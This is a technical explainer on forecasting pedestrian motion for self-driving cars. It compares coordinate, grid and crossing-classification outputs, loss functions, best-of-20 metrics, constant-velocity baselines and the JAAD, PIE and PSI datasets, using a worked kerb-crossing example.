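# Forecasting pedestrian motion for autonomous vehicles: predicting coordinates or choosing among actions

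## What a pedestrian forecast contains and what the car does with it

Pedestrian motion forecasting estimates where people on foot will be, or what they will do, over the next few seconds. An automated car needs this estimate because its decisions take time to have any effect. At 50 km/h it needs about 20 m to stop even under hard braking, and a person can walk from the kerb into its path in under two seconds. Some forecasters output future positions in metres, while others output probabilities for a short list of actions, such as waiting or crossing. The choice affects how much work remains for the software that sets the car's speed.

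### From sensors to brakes

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces the usual design of a self-driving car to the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles run by the US military's research agency. Since then, most developers have split the driving software into modules that pass results from perception to prediction, then to planning and control.

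A pedestrian forecast starts with sensor data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each type of sensor contributes in the company's robotaxis. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, supplies three-dimensional shape. Cameras supply colour and text, so the software can read traffic lights and street signs. Radar supplies speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. A detector then locates the objects in this data, and a tracker links the detections over time, so that the software treats a pedestrian in successive frames as the same person. This produces a history of each person's positions, which most forecasters take as input.

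*Discrete Residual Flow for Probabilistic Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (Jain, Casas and colleagues, 2019) describes one such chain, built at Uber's former self-driving unit. The tracker matched detections over time and smoothed them with an unscented Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving object's state from noisy measurements. The forecaster received up to six seconds of history at five frames a second, drawn onto a map that also showed crosswalks, lanes and the state of the traffic lights.

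The forecast then goes to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. The planner compares the paths open to the car with the forecast for everyone nearby, and control software turns the chosen path into steering and braking. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a more integrated design, in which a single decoder predicts what other road users will do and also generates the car's own path. A separate layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

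Some cars have no forecast that an engineer could inspect. In a monolithic end-to-end system, one network maps sensor data directly to a path or to steering commands. Nobody has to label intermediate outputs, and training adjusts the whole network toward good driving. But Wang and colleagues point out that without explicit predictions it is hard to assess the model's reasoning about the people around the car. They also describe a compromise in which developers keep separate modules but train them together. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the point about inspection is still valid.

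### Why detection alone comes too late

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s) in a 25 mph school zone, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The girl got out of the last car in a queue of five, moved to the front of that car and crossed quickly through the gap. The Waymo car braked but still hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

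Waymo said, in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. If so, the car detected her promptly but still had no room to stop. Five days after the crash, NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car had been appropriately cautious given the school, the drop-off hour and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). This is a question about anticipation, and a harder one than most forecasters address, because a model that extends the tracks of visible pedestrians has no track to extend when a pedestrian is hidden behind a car.

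Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) is 40 m from a pedestrian standing in plain view at the kerb. If the car keeps its course, it will pass through the strip of road between 2.5 m and 4.5 m from the kerb. The pedestrian waits with probability 0.7 or steps out now at 1.4 m/s with probability 0.3. The car covers the 40 m in about 2.9 s. If the pedestrian steps out, they will be 4.0 m from the kerb by then, inside the strip.

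How long can the car put off braking? With speed v, a delay t between the decision and the brakes taking hold, and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

vt + v²/(2a).

The car travels 4.2 m during a delay of 0.3 s. Braking gently at 3 m/s² takes another 32 m, for a total of about 36 m, and braking hard at 6 m/s² takes another 16 m, for a total of about 20 m. The car therefore has just under 4 m, or about 0.3 s, to spare if it brakes gently, and 20 m, or about 1.4 s, if it brakes hard.

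Suppose the software brakes only when it detects someone inside the strip. The crossing pedestrian enters the strip after 1.8 s, when the car is 15 m away and needs 20 m to stop. Even with hard braking, the car reaches the pedestrian's path at about 28 km/h, with the pedestrian 4.3 m out and still in front of it. A better rule would be to brake for anyone walking toward the strip, but that already relies on the simplest kind of forecast, which assumes that people will keep moving as they are.

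A constant-motion forecast cannot predict that a pedestrian standing at the kerb will step out. Traffic-safety researchers often measure danger by time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections* (Avineri, Gil and Aperstein, 2026) cites bands in common use, in which a time below about 1.5 s counts as a severe conflict and 1.5 to 3 s as a more critical interaction than anything longer. The crossing pedestrian, at 2.9 s, falls in the second band. While the same person is standing still, there is no time to collision, because constant motion leaves them on the pavement. Once they set off, at five frames a second, the car receives only one new position before the last moment for gentle braking, with the pedestrian 0.28 m from where they stood, and seven before the last moment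 for hard braking. A forecast helps here mainly by letting the car slow down early and gently, based on cues other than a completed first step.

### The same pedestrian in three forms

Coordinate regression predicts future positions as real-valued coordinates. Avineri and colleagues' models take eight positions covering 1.6 s and predict a single track of twelve (x, y) positions covering the next 2.4 s. Coordinate regression can also output a continuous probability distribution, such as a mixture of several bell-shaped curves, each with its own centre, spread and weight.

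A grid forecast divides the map into cells and gives a probability for each cell at each future time. Jain and colleagues use cells half a metre square and fifty future times, out to 10 s. Each of their forecasts is for one pedestrian, and its probabilities add up to 1 at each time. Other grid forecasts, which Wang and colleagues call occupancy, give the probability that anyone is in the cell.

In action selection, the model assigns a probability to each action in an action set, a finite list of things the pedestrian might do. The list can contain just waiting and crossing. *From GEV to ResLogit* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026) uses nine actions for the next second: slowing down, keeping pace or speeding up, each combined with veering left, going straight or veering right. The speed changes are relative to the current speed, so they have no meaning for someone standing still. The shorter list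 therefore suits a pedestrian at the kerb better.

Here is what each form would contain for that pedestrian if the forecaster had the probabilities right.

| Form of output | Content for the moment the car arrives, 2.9 s ahead | What the planner must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate regression, single point | One distance from the kerb, such as 0 m | How likely the pedestrian is to be anywhere else |
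| Coordinate regression, distribution | A peak of weight 0.7 at 0 m and a peak of weight 0.3 at 4.0 m | How much of the weight lies within the strip |
| Grid forecast | 0.7 spread over cells at the kerb, 0.3 over cells about 4 m out | The sum over the cells in the strip |
| Action selection | Wait 0.7, step out 0.3 | Where each action would put the pedestrian by then |

The pedestrian's future is multimodal, meaning that it has several separate likely outcomes with little in between. Every row except the single point can express this. If training has pushed the single point toward the average outcome, it will lie 1.2 m from the kerb, where neither course of action would put the pedestrian.

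The forecast in the last row leaves the planner the most to work out. Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues (2019), in *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction*, distinguish a path, which is a sequence of positions, from a trajectory, which is a path with timing. A planner needs the timing. A pedestrian who sets off 1.5 s later along the same path is only 1.9 m out when the car arrives and has not reached the strip. "Will cross" correctly describes both this pedestrian and the one who set off earlier. To use that forecast, the planner has to add a starting time and a walking speed, and an error in either can put the pedestrian in the wrong place even when the probability is good.

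### Two questions that are easy to run together

Forecasters differ in whether their output is continuous or discrete, and in whether it describes a position or a behaviour. People often mention only the first difference, which they also call regression against classification. Coordinates are continuous and describe position. A grid forecast also describes position, but it is discrete and technically a classifier, with patches of ground as its classes. Actions such as "wait" and "step out" are discrete and describe behaviour. A 

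description of behaviour can also be continuous, since Wang and colleagues count a predicted goal point among the ways to represent an intention, and a goal point can be a pair of real numbers.

Jain and colleagues compared ways of producing a forecast from the same type of underlying network, using 481,927 pedestrian trajectories from several North American cities. When they replaced the best continuous mixture with independent probabilities for each cell, the average negative log-likelihood, an error score explained below, fell from 3.01 to 2.45. This is good evidence for making position discrete, at least on their data and against mixtures that they found unstable to train, but it is not evidence for action selection, since nothing in either model represents an action. In one scene, the full model's grid showed three clear concentrations of probability, which the researchers interpreted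 as stopping, crossing straight over and crossing while skirting a car. A planner that received the grid would get the probability for each cell without those labels.

Converting an action into coordinates is also easier than the reverse. An action, a speed and a starting time are enough to compute a position. But a pedestrian forecast to be 1 m into the road might be starting to cross or leaning out to look past a parked van.

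### Horizon and measures of error

The horizon is how far into the future a forecast reaches. Rudenko and colleagues call a horizon of 1 to 2 s short-term. In the kerb example, the 2.4 s horizon used by Avineri and colleagues would end with the pedestrian already in the strip and the car still 6.7 m away. The planner would have to extend the forecast by another half second. A model that predicts a single one-second move would have to run three times in a row.

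Displacement error is the distance in metres between the predicted and the actual position. If d₁, d₂, … d_T are the distances at the T future time steps, the average displacement error (ADE) is their mean and the final displacement error (FDE) is the last of them, d_T. If the forecast is that the pedestrian waits, but the pedestrian crosses, the FDE at 2.9 s is 4.0 m and the ADE is about 2.0 m. Forecasting a crossing that never happens gets the same scores, though the first mistake may cause a collision and the second an unnecessary stop. Error also grows with the horizon. The best model of Jain and colleagues was off by an average of 0.35 m at 1 s, 0.62 m at 3 s and 2.71 m at 10 s, which is more than the width of the strip.

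Displacement error suits single predictions. For a forecast with several outcomes, researchers often compute the expected error, weighting the error at each possible position by its forecast probability. Rudenko and colleagues warn that this favours point predictions. In the kerb example, a forecaster that gives the true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, has an expected final error of about 1.7 m, averaged over many such encounters. One that always predicts waiting scores better, with an error of 1.2 m, even though it misses every pedestrian who steps out.

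Log-likelihood avoids this. It is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so higher is better. Its negative, where lower is better, serves as a training loss. If the pedestrian steps out, a model that gave this a probability of 0.3 scores −1.2, one that gave it 0.05 scores −3.0, and one that gave it zero scores minus infinity. The measure also reflects errors in earlier stages, such as detection and tracking. When Jain and colleagues replaced hand-annotated tracks with tracks from their own detector, in the same scenarios, their model's average negative log-likelihood rose from 2.37 to 2.98. The geometric mean of the probability it gave to the correct cell therefore fell by nearly half. Some of that drop is probably due to shorter histories, since they accepted detected tracks with as few as three past frames.

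A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the pedestrians it gives a 0.3 chance of stepping out, about three in ten should do so. Calibration matters when a planner uses these probabilities to decide whether to brake. Jain and colleagues found that the models they tested were somewhat overconfident.

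## Forecasting positions as coordinates

Nearly all recent coordinate predictors are neural networks. Their designers choose the inputs, an encoder that compresses them into a vector, a decoder that turns the vector into future positions, and a loss, the number that training minimizes. The loss deserves the most attention because it determines what the output coordinates mean and whether a planner can get a probability from them.

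### From a track to a prediction

In *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, Li, Feng and Krueger (2026) recorded people walking among automated shuttles in virtual reality and built a small model to predict their paths. The inputs are the pedestrian's recent positions and speed, the distance to the shuttles, the direction of gaze, and four fixed facts about the encounter, such as the angle of approach and whether the shuttle yields. Three long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary, encode the motion, the distances and the gaze separately. The model joins the three summaries and the fixed facts into one vector, and a few ordinary layers turn that vector into all the future positions at once. Gaze and context together cut the final displacement error by 8.47%. A car can rarely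 measure gaze, though, and usually has to use the direction of the head instead.

Whether a network receives absolute positions or relative movements also matters. In *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) used ETH/UCY, the field's most common benchmark, which contains 1,950 pedestrians filmed in five scenes on campuses and walking streets. Researchers usually train on four scenes and test on the fifth. In the scene called Hotel, most people walk at right angles to the main direction in the other scenes, and a plain LSTM missed by 2.91 m on average, compared with 0.27 m for extending each person's last movement in a straight line. Schöller and colleagues concluded that networks learn the usual walking directions of the training scenes, even without a map. To reduce this effect, they suggest giving the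 network relative movements instead of absolute positions and randomly rotating the training tracks.

A developer can also start with a straight-line forecast and train a network to correct it. *TrajMamba* (Peng, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) extrapolates a pedestrian's bounding box in the car's camera image from its average movement over the last five frames, then predicts only the deviation from that extrapolation. *MUSCLE-NET* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also forecasts boxes in the image, using the car's speed and the positions of 18 body joints as extra inputs. Both models output positions in pixels, which a planner must still convert to metres on the road.

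### Why squared error predicts the average

The simplest loss is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual position. Let x be the input, Y the pedestrian's position at some future time, and c the model's prediction. For each coordinate,

E[(Y − c)² | x] = Var(Y | x) + (E[Y | x] − c)².

This result follows from writing Y − c as (Y − E[Y | x]) + (E[Y | x] − c), squaring it, and averaging over Y given x. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean average to zero. The remaining terms are the variance of Y given x, which doesn't depend on the prediction c, and (E[Y | x] − c)², which is zero when c equals the conditional mean E[Y | x]. With enough data and capacity, training on squared error therefore pushes a network toward the average of all the futures that followed similar inputs.

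The pedestrian at the kerb either waits, with probability 0.7, or is 4.0 m out when the car arrives. If the network predicts a distance c from the kerb, the expected squared error is 0.7c² + 0.3(4.0 − c)². This is smallest at c = 1.2 m, where it is 3.4 m², compared with 4.8 m² for predicting "waits" and 11.2 m² for predicting "crosses". The car's strip begins 2.5 m out, so a planner that checks only the predicted point finds no conflict, even though the chance of one is 30%. The predicted point would not enter the strip until the chance of stepping out passed about 62%. More data would not help, because the prediction already minimises the expected squared error.

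Other losses move the predicted point, but a planner still can't recover the 30% from it. Absolute error is smallest at the median, which here is 0 m. Peng and colleagues use smooth L1, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If the errors are in metres and the changeover is at 1, this loss is smallest at 0.43 m in this example.

### One Gaussian per time step

The obvious remedy is to predict a spread as well as a position. Social LSTM, published in 2016 and still among the most influential models in the field, did this. It runs an LSTM for each pedestrian, pools the summaries of people near one another, and outputs a two-dimensional Gaussian for each future step. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, the negative log-likelihood of the actual position y is

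½(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) + ½ log det Σ + log 2π.

The first term penalises misses, more heavily where the model predicted a small spread, and the second penalises a large spread. If Σ is a fixed multiple of the identity matrix, the loss is again squared error, up to a scale factor and a constant. At each step, Li and colleagues' decoder outputs two numbers for the mean and three for a triangular matrix U. It then computes Σ = UᵀU, which prevents training from producing an impossible covariance.

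The best-fitting single Gaussian has the same mean and variance as the data. At the kerb, its mean is 1.2 m and its standard deviation is about 1.85 m. A planner now needs very little computation to get a probability for the strip, only one pass through the network and a standard formula, but the result is about 20% instead of 30%. Roughly a quarter of the Gaussian's probability lies behind the kerb. The Gaussian can also overestimate the probability. For a car whose strip ran from 0.5 to 2.5 m, it would give about 41%, though neither outcome puts the pedestrian there when the car arrives.

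The spreads from real Gaussian predictors are also often wrong, even as summaries. In *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) checked how often people ended up inside the predicted ellipses. About 86% should be within two standard deviations, but for Social LSTM on the ETH scene, only about 67% were. The researchers argue that training can lower the loss more easily by improving the mean than by learning a meaningful covariance, so they designed a loss that fits the spread directly. With the new loss, another model's average error on ETH rose from 1.14 m to 3.25 m, but a simulated robot that planned with its forecasts collided in 9% of scenarios instead of 20%. Choosing the version with the lower displacement error would therefore have led to more collisions. However, there were only 44 scenarios, and when the robot used Social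 LSTM's forecasts on the same scene, the new loss raised its collision rate from 9% to 16%.

### Several Gaussians at once

A mixture density network, an idea from the 1990s, outputs several Gaussians and a weight for each:

p(y | x) = π₁N(y; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_M N(y; μ_M, Σ_M), with the weights π adding up to 1.

The loss is the negative logarithm of this sum. Each training example mostly adjusts the component that already contributes most to the probability of the observed outcome. Components can therefore specialise, one in people who wait and another in people who cross. But one component can also end up modelling every case while the rest go unused, which is one reason such models can be hard to train.

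Suppose training succeeds at the kerb and each component has a standard deviation of 0.3 m. The component at 4.0 m then has 95% of its probability inside the strip, and the planner computes 0.3 × 0.95, or about 29%. This still takes only one pass through the network and a small calculation per component.

A planner also needs to know which probabilities belong together over time. If a model gives a 30% chance of a person being in the strip at one step and 30% at the next, the chance of a conflict at some point could be 30%, when the same futures account for both figures, or as much as 60%, when different ones do. Separate mixtures for each step can't distinguish these cases. Trajectron++, from 2020, avoids the problem by attaching its weights to whole futures. Its network first outputs a probability for each value of a discrete hidden variable z, then a distribution over trajectories for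 each value:

p(trajectory | x) = Σₖ P(z = k | x) · p(trajectory | x, z = k).

Trajectron++ also represents the people and vehicles in a scene as a graph, so that a nearby car can affect the forecast for a pedestrian. Each value of the latent variable z roughly corresponds to a behaviour, but these behaviours aren't labelled in training. A value such as z = 3 isn't defined to mean crossing, and it may not match any single recognisable action.

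### Samplers and the best of K guesses

Social GAN, from 2018, dropped the explicit formula for probability. Its generator takes the observed tracks and some random numbers and outputs one future. New random numbers give another. A second network learns to tell generated futures from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. Social GAN adds what its developers called a variety loss, which draws K guesses and counts only the closest:

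L = min( ‖y − ŷ₁‖, …, ‖y − ŷ_K‖ ).

The other K − 1 guesses incur no penalty, so they can spread out, and the model no longer collapses to the average. But Thiede and Brahma (2019) proved in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that, for large K, the best sampler under this loss has a density roughly proportional to the square root of the true one, so it guesses rare futures too often and common ones too seldom. The proof covers one dimension. Where the model's density is p, there are about Kp guesses per unit length, and the nearest guess is at a distance proportional to 1/(Kp). The expected loss is therefore proportional to the sum of (true density)/(Kp) over all regions. Minimising it, with total probability held at 1, makes p proportional to √(true density). Their simulations in ten dimensions also supported an exponent near one half.

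With two sharply separate outcomes the distortion is worse. Let q be the share of guesses in which the pedestrian at the kerb crosses. The expected best-of-K error is

4.0 × [0.3(1 − q)ᴷ + 0.7qᴷ] metres,

since the model misses only if all K guesses choose the wrong outcome. For K = 20 the minimum is at q = 0.49. If the true chance of crossing were 5% instead of 30%, the minimum would be at q = 0.46. A planner that treated the share of crossing guesses as a probability would get nearly the same number for both pedestrians.

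The same fault affects scoring. Most papers report the lowest displacement error among 20 samples, often written minADE₂₀ and minFDE₂₀. Suppose a pedestrian has a 1% chance of stepping out, with the same 4.0 m between the outcomes. A model that samples crossings 1% of the time has an expected best-of-20 error of 3.3 cm. A model that samples them half the time scores better, with an expected error of less than a hundredth of a millimetre, although a planner using it would brake for half the people standing at kerbs. Log-likelihood ranks the models correctly, with an average of −0.06 for the first and −0.69 for the second.

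Thiede and Brahma found traces of this flattening in the real Social GAN. On one ETH/UCY scene, they sharpened its sampled distribution by raising it to a power, which should undo the flattening. This improved the log-likelihood from −5.57 to −5.24 at the first future step and from −5.87 to −5.77 at the second. It did not help from the third step on, probably because too many people ended up where the model had already put little probability. *FlowATC* (2026), a study of aircraft, illustrates the scoring problem with a widely scattered set of samples that matches a well-calibrated set on best-of-20 error but has a much lower likelihood. The two measures can also rank designs differently. In *Legs Over Arms* (2026), which tests forecasts made from a robot's viewpoint, adding the positions of all body joints lowered the best-of-samples ADE from 0.39 m to 0.37 m but slightly worsened the negative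 log-likelihood, from 0.86 to 0.88. Adding only the lower-body joints improved both, to 0.34 m and 0.65.

Even when a sampler's probabilities are correct, the planner must estimate the risk of a crossing by counting the samples that contain one. With 20 samples, the estimate of a 30% risk has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and there is an 82% chance that a 1% risk produces no crossing in any sample. A thousand samples would reduce the standard error for the 30% risk to 1.4 points but take up to fifty times the computation.

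### Predicting the goal first

Some models split the forecast into where a person is heading and how they will get there. The learned versions often sample an endpoint and then fill in the path. Wu, Ruenz and colleagues, in *Goal-Oriented Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, avoid sampling. They divide the surroundings into goal regions, estimate the probability of each from the pedestrian's track, and compute

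P(position at time t) = Σ over goals P(goal) × P(position at time t | goal).

For each goal, a Markov chain moves probability between cells at each step according to likely headings and speeds. The output is a grid forecast, but the decomposition works equally well with continuous coordinates. The same input always gives the same output, whereas a sampler's result changes from run to run. Wu and colleagues consider this consistency important for assessing collision risk. The amount of computation grows with the number of goals, and the developer needs a way to place them. Wu and colleagues criticise earlier procedures, such as putting goals on pavements by rule, for leaving it unclear why one spot counts as a goal and the spot beside it does not. They designed their own method of generating goal regions to remove this ambiguity.

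A goal model gives the planner a readable statement such as "70% this pavement, 30% the far side", but the planner should not use the 30% directly as the risk of a conflict. A pedestrian may be almost certain to want the far pavement and still be likely to let the car pass first. Only the part of the model that handles timing can distinguish wanting to cross from crossing before the car, and Wu and colleagues hold the goal probabilities fixed over the whole horizon. The probabilities from goal models can at least be tested. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) tests them using both the probability given to the true goal and the likelihood over map cells.

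### Diffusion

Diffusion models are the newest widely used family of samplers. In training, noise gradually corrupts a real trajectory y₀ until nothing of it is left. After s steps the corrupted version is

y_s = √a_s · y₀ + √(1 − a_s) · ε,

where ε is random Gaussian noise and a_s shrinks from nearly 1 toward 0. A network learns to undo the corruption one small step at a time. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, conditioned on what the car has observed. At the kerb, some starting noises would end with the pedestrian waiting and others with the pedestrian 4.0 m out. The usual training loss is a bound on the log-likelihood, so it has no built-in tendency to flatten the probabilities as the variety loss does.

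Diffusion sampling takes a lot of computation because every sample needs its own chain of steps. Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, try to avoid most of this computation. Their model gives each of several futures an explicit probability, in the same form as Trajectron++, and runs the diffusion chain once for each. A small extra network then estimates how sharply the likelihood falls off around each path and converts this into a Gaussian for every time step. The planner again receives a mixture and can calculate the risk directly. A full forecast takes 12.9 ms on a workstation graphics card, including 0.6 ms for the extra network. Drawing 64 to 256 samples and fitting a mixture to them took up to seven times as long.

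Xue and colleagues then simulated a robot walking through a junction among pedestrians. With twelve pedestrians, the robot succeeded in 92% of runs using their method, 86–89% using the sampled mixtures, 85% using a Kalman filter that assumed constant velocity, and 65% with no forecast. With nine pedestrians, the constant-velocity filter reached 90% and the sampled mixtures only 82–83%, even though the mixtures had much better likelihoods. They attribute this to the time that sampling takes, which limits how often the robot can update its plan. Simulated pedestrians who follow fixed avoidance rules are weak evidence about real ones, but a late forecast would also be a problem on a real street.

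### The straight line is hard to beat

The constant-velocity model repeats the last observed movement:

predicted position after n steps = p_t + n(p_t − p_{t−1}).

The constant-velocity model has no parameters to train and uses no information about maps or other people. Schöller and colleagues compared it with neural networks on ETH/UCY, observing 3.2 s of motion and predicting the next 4.8 s. Its average ADE was 0.39 m and its average FDE was 0.83 m. The two strongest single-guess networks had ADEs of 0.44 m and 0.45 m, and FDEs of 0.91 m and 0.94 m, respectively. Schöller and colleagues then generated multiple predictions from the constant-velocity model by rotating its direction by random angles with a standard deviation of 25°. Its best-of-20 ADE was 0.28 m, against 0.32 m for Social GAN. Since Social GAN was designed to produce socially plausible futures, losing to randomly rotated straight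 lines casts doubt on both the model and the best-of-20 score.

These margins depend on the test procedure. Schöller and colleagues accepted sequences with as few as two future positions, which probably made the task easier, and took some competing models' results from the original papers. Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, measured 0.52 m and 1.14 m for the straight line. *TrajEvo* (2025) reports almost the same figures, and a best-of-20 ADE of 0.47 m for the randomised version, well above the 0.28 m that beat Social GAN. Newer networks do clearly better with 20 guesses, and the best in Uhlemann and colleagues' test, AgentFormer, reached 0.23 m.

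A car has to act on roughly one guess, or on a few with probabilities. In *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024) replayed 4 hours and 15 minutes of sensor recordings from a research car in Tartu, Estonia, through the car's full driving software. The predictors ran on a laptop, received tracks from the car's own detector, and had 0.4 s to respond. The table gives the ADE of the closest guess, in metres, over a 4.8 s horizon.

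| Model | 1 guess | 5 guesses | 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.61 | – | – |
| PECNet | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| SGNet | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| GATraj | 1.87 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.59 | 1.91 | too slow |

With one guess, no network beat the straight-line baseline. The same GATraj network was 17% worse than the baseline with one guess and 43% better with ten. Zabolotnii and colleagues note that extra guesses can do harm on the road, because the car may have to react to an improbable one that crosses its path. The comparison puts the networks at a disadvantage because they were trained on other datasets with cleaner tracks, but a developer who buys a pretrained model will face much the same conditions.

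A constant-velocity model still works poorly at the kerb because it cannot predict a standing pedestrian's first step. It scores well on average because most people, most of the time, keep walking as they are, and the average hides the few who step out. Weighting errors by danger, as a later section describes, changes this assessment.

### What the newest models publish

*A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares recent models on ETH/UCY by best-of-20 error. It lists Trajectron++ at 0.20 m ADE and 0.39 m FDE, and Resonance, a 2025 model, at 0.17 m and 0.28 m. ADE improved by 3 cm over five years. When Uhlemann and colleagues ran Trajectron++ themselves, they got an ADE of 0.27 m, which they attribute to known problems with how its data represented speed and acceleration. That 7 cm discrepancy is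 more than twice the improvement. FDE improved more, by 11 cm, and Chen and colleagues' own model, built on Resonance, lowers it further on one of the university scenes, from 0.41 m to 0.34 m.

Neither the ETH/UCY comparison nor the companion comparison on the Stanford Drone Dataset, another common benchmark, includes likelihoods or calibration figures. Omitting them is standard practice. *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, lists minADE and minFDE with 20 guesses as the primary measures for pedestrians. Peng and colleagues, who forecast boxes in the camera image, report four kinds of pixel error and no probabilities.

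There are exceptions. Xue and colleagues and *Legs Over Arms* publish log-likelihoods, and Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues publish calibration. *AeroCast* (2026), which uses a mixture density network to forecast the motion of flying obstacles, reports both alongside best-of-5 errors. Log-likelihoods are hard to compare across papers because some are for whole trajectories and others for single positions, and because their values depend on the units. For a model that produces samples but no likelihood, Thiede and Brahma recommend drawing many samples, fitting a smooth density to them at each future step, and computing the log-likelihood of the actual positions. Anyone with recorded tracks can run this test before relying on the model's probabilities.

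## Classifying whether a pedestrian will cross

The smallest useful action set has two members, crossing and not crossing. A classifier for it outputs the probability of crossing, which for the pedestrian at the kerb should be about 0.3. It doesn't predict a position, so it can't make the squared-error mistake of predicting a spot between two outcomes. But published classifiers don't all define "crossing" the same way.

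### Wanting to cross, crossing and being in the way

In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) distinguish three prediction targets. Intention is the pedestrian's desire to get to the other side. Action is the observable event of crossing in front of the car. Event risk is where the pedestrian will be relative to the car at a fixed later time. They complain that researchers use "intention prediction" and "action prediction" almost interchangeably, when nearly all of them are predicting actions.

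A pedestrian who wants to cross but waits for the car to pass has the intention without performing the action of crossing in front of it. Presence depends on the time and place being asked about, so a pedestrian who does cross may be on the road but outside the car's path when the car arrives.

In PIE, a dataset described below, observers judged that 70% of the pedestrians wanted to cross, but only 28% crossed in front of the car. Even with perfect estimates of intention, a planner that treated intention as a crossing warning would react to more than half of the pedestrians who don't cross in front of the car.

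Intention is also harder to learn. When Rasouli and Kotseruba tested four models on PIE's intention labels (wants to cross, doesn't, unsure), the most accurate scored 76%, while always answering "wants to cross" would have scored 75%. For event risk, they divided the camera image into twelve vertical bands and had the models predict which band the pedestrian would be in 3 s later, treating mirror-image bands as one class. The best model was right 80% of the time, but its average accuracy per class was 42%, because most of its correct predictions were for people near the edges of the image. The remaining results in this section are for action labels unless stated otherwise.

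### JAAD, PIE and PSI

Researchers train and test most crossing classifiers on two sets of dashcam video. JAAD has 346 clips of 5 to 10 s from North America and Europe. According to *GLANCE-LT* (Vinkestijn and You, 2026), JAAD marks 2,786 pedestrians, 686 of them with behaviour labels. The action label records whether the pedestrian crossed in front of the car. For the intention label, annotators simply gave "no intention" to bystanders and "intention" to everyone else. Rasouli and Kotseruba, who helped create the dataset, consider the intention label too biased to use.

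PIE has more than six hours of driving footage from Toronto, all in clear weather, with 1,842 pedestrians. It follows JAAD's labeling scheme but, according to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), extends the labels to vehicles and traffic devices. It also includes the car's measured speed, whereas JAAD has only categories such as "moving slow". PIE's intention labels are the averaged answers of people who watched short clips and were asked whether the pedestrian wanted to cross.

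Jing, Chen and colleagues (2021) object in *PSI* that such a label mixes a general plan to cross with the decision to go now, and treats intention as fixed at a single moment when it can change during the encounter. Their narrower label is the intention to cross the car's path at a particular place before the car gets there. They drew 196 encounters at random from more than 3,000 near-conflicts that 110 ordinary drivers had recorded over a year. Between 9 and 24 licensed drivers then labelled each 15-second video frame by frame as "cross", "not cross" or "not sure", and explained every change of mind. Over 30% of the videos had a moment when no answer had the support of half the annotators, so a model that disagrees with the most common answer at such a moment hasn't clearly made a mistake.

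In PSI's standard intention task, a model observes 15 frames and predicts the label for the 16th, a thirtieth of a second later. This is closer to recognizing a pedestrian's current intention than to forecasting. Even so, Jing and colleagues' best model was right only 63% of the time.

Most researchers using JAAD and PIE follow a benchmark published in 2021. The model receives 16 frames, about half a second of video, ending one to two seconds before an event. The event is the start of the crossing if the pedestrian crosses, and otherwise the last frame in which the pedestrian is visible. The benchmark selects its windows by counting back from a moment that no one on the road can know in advance. It has no windows from, say, six seconds before a crossing, when it would be correct to predict that the pedestrian won't cross within two seconds.

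The classes are unbalanced. In Rasouli and Kotseruba's test samples, which end one to three seconds before the event, crossings make up 28% of PIE and 18% of JAAD. Always predicting "not crossing" would miss every crossing but still be 72% accurate on PIE and 82% accurate on JAAD. Some papers also report results on JAAD-beh, a subset restricted to pedestrians with behaviour labels. Vinkestijn and You found that crossers made up half of the JAAD-beh windows one second before the event.

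### From half a second of video to a probability

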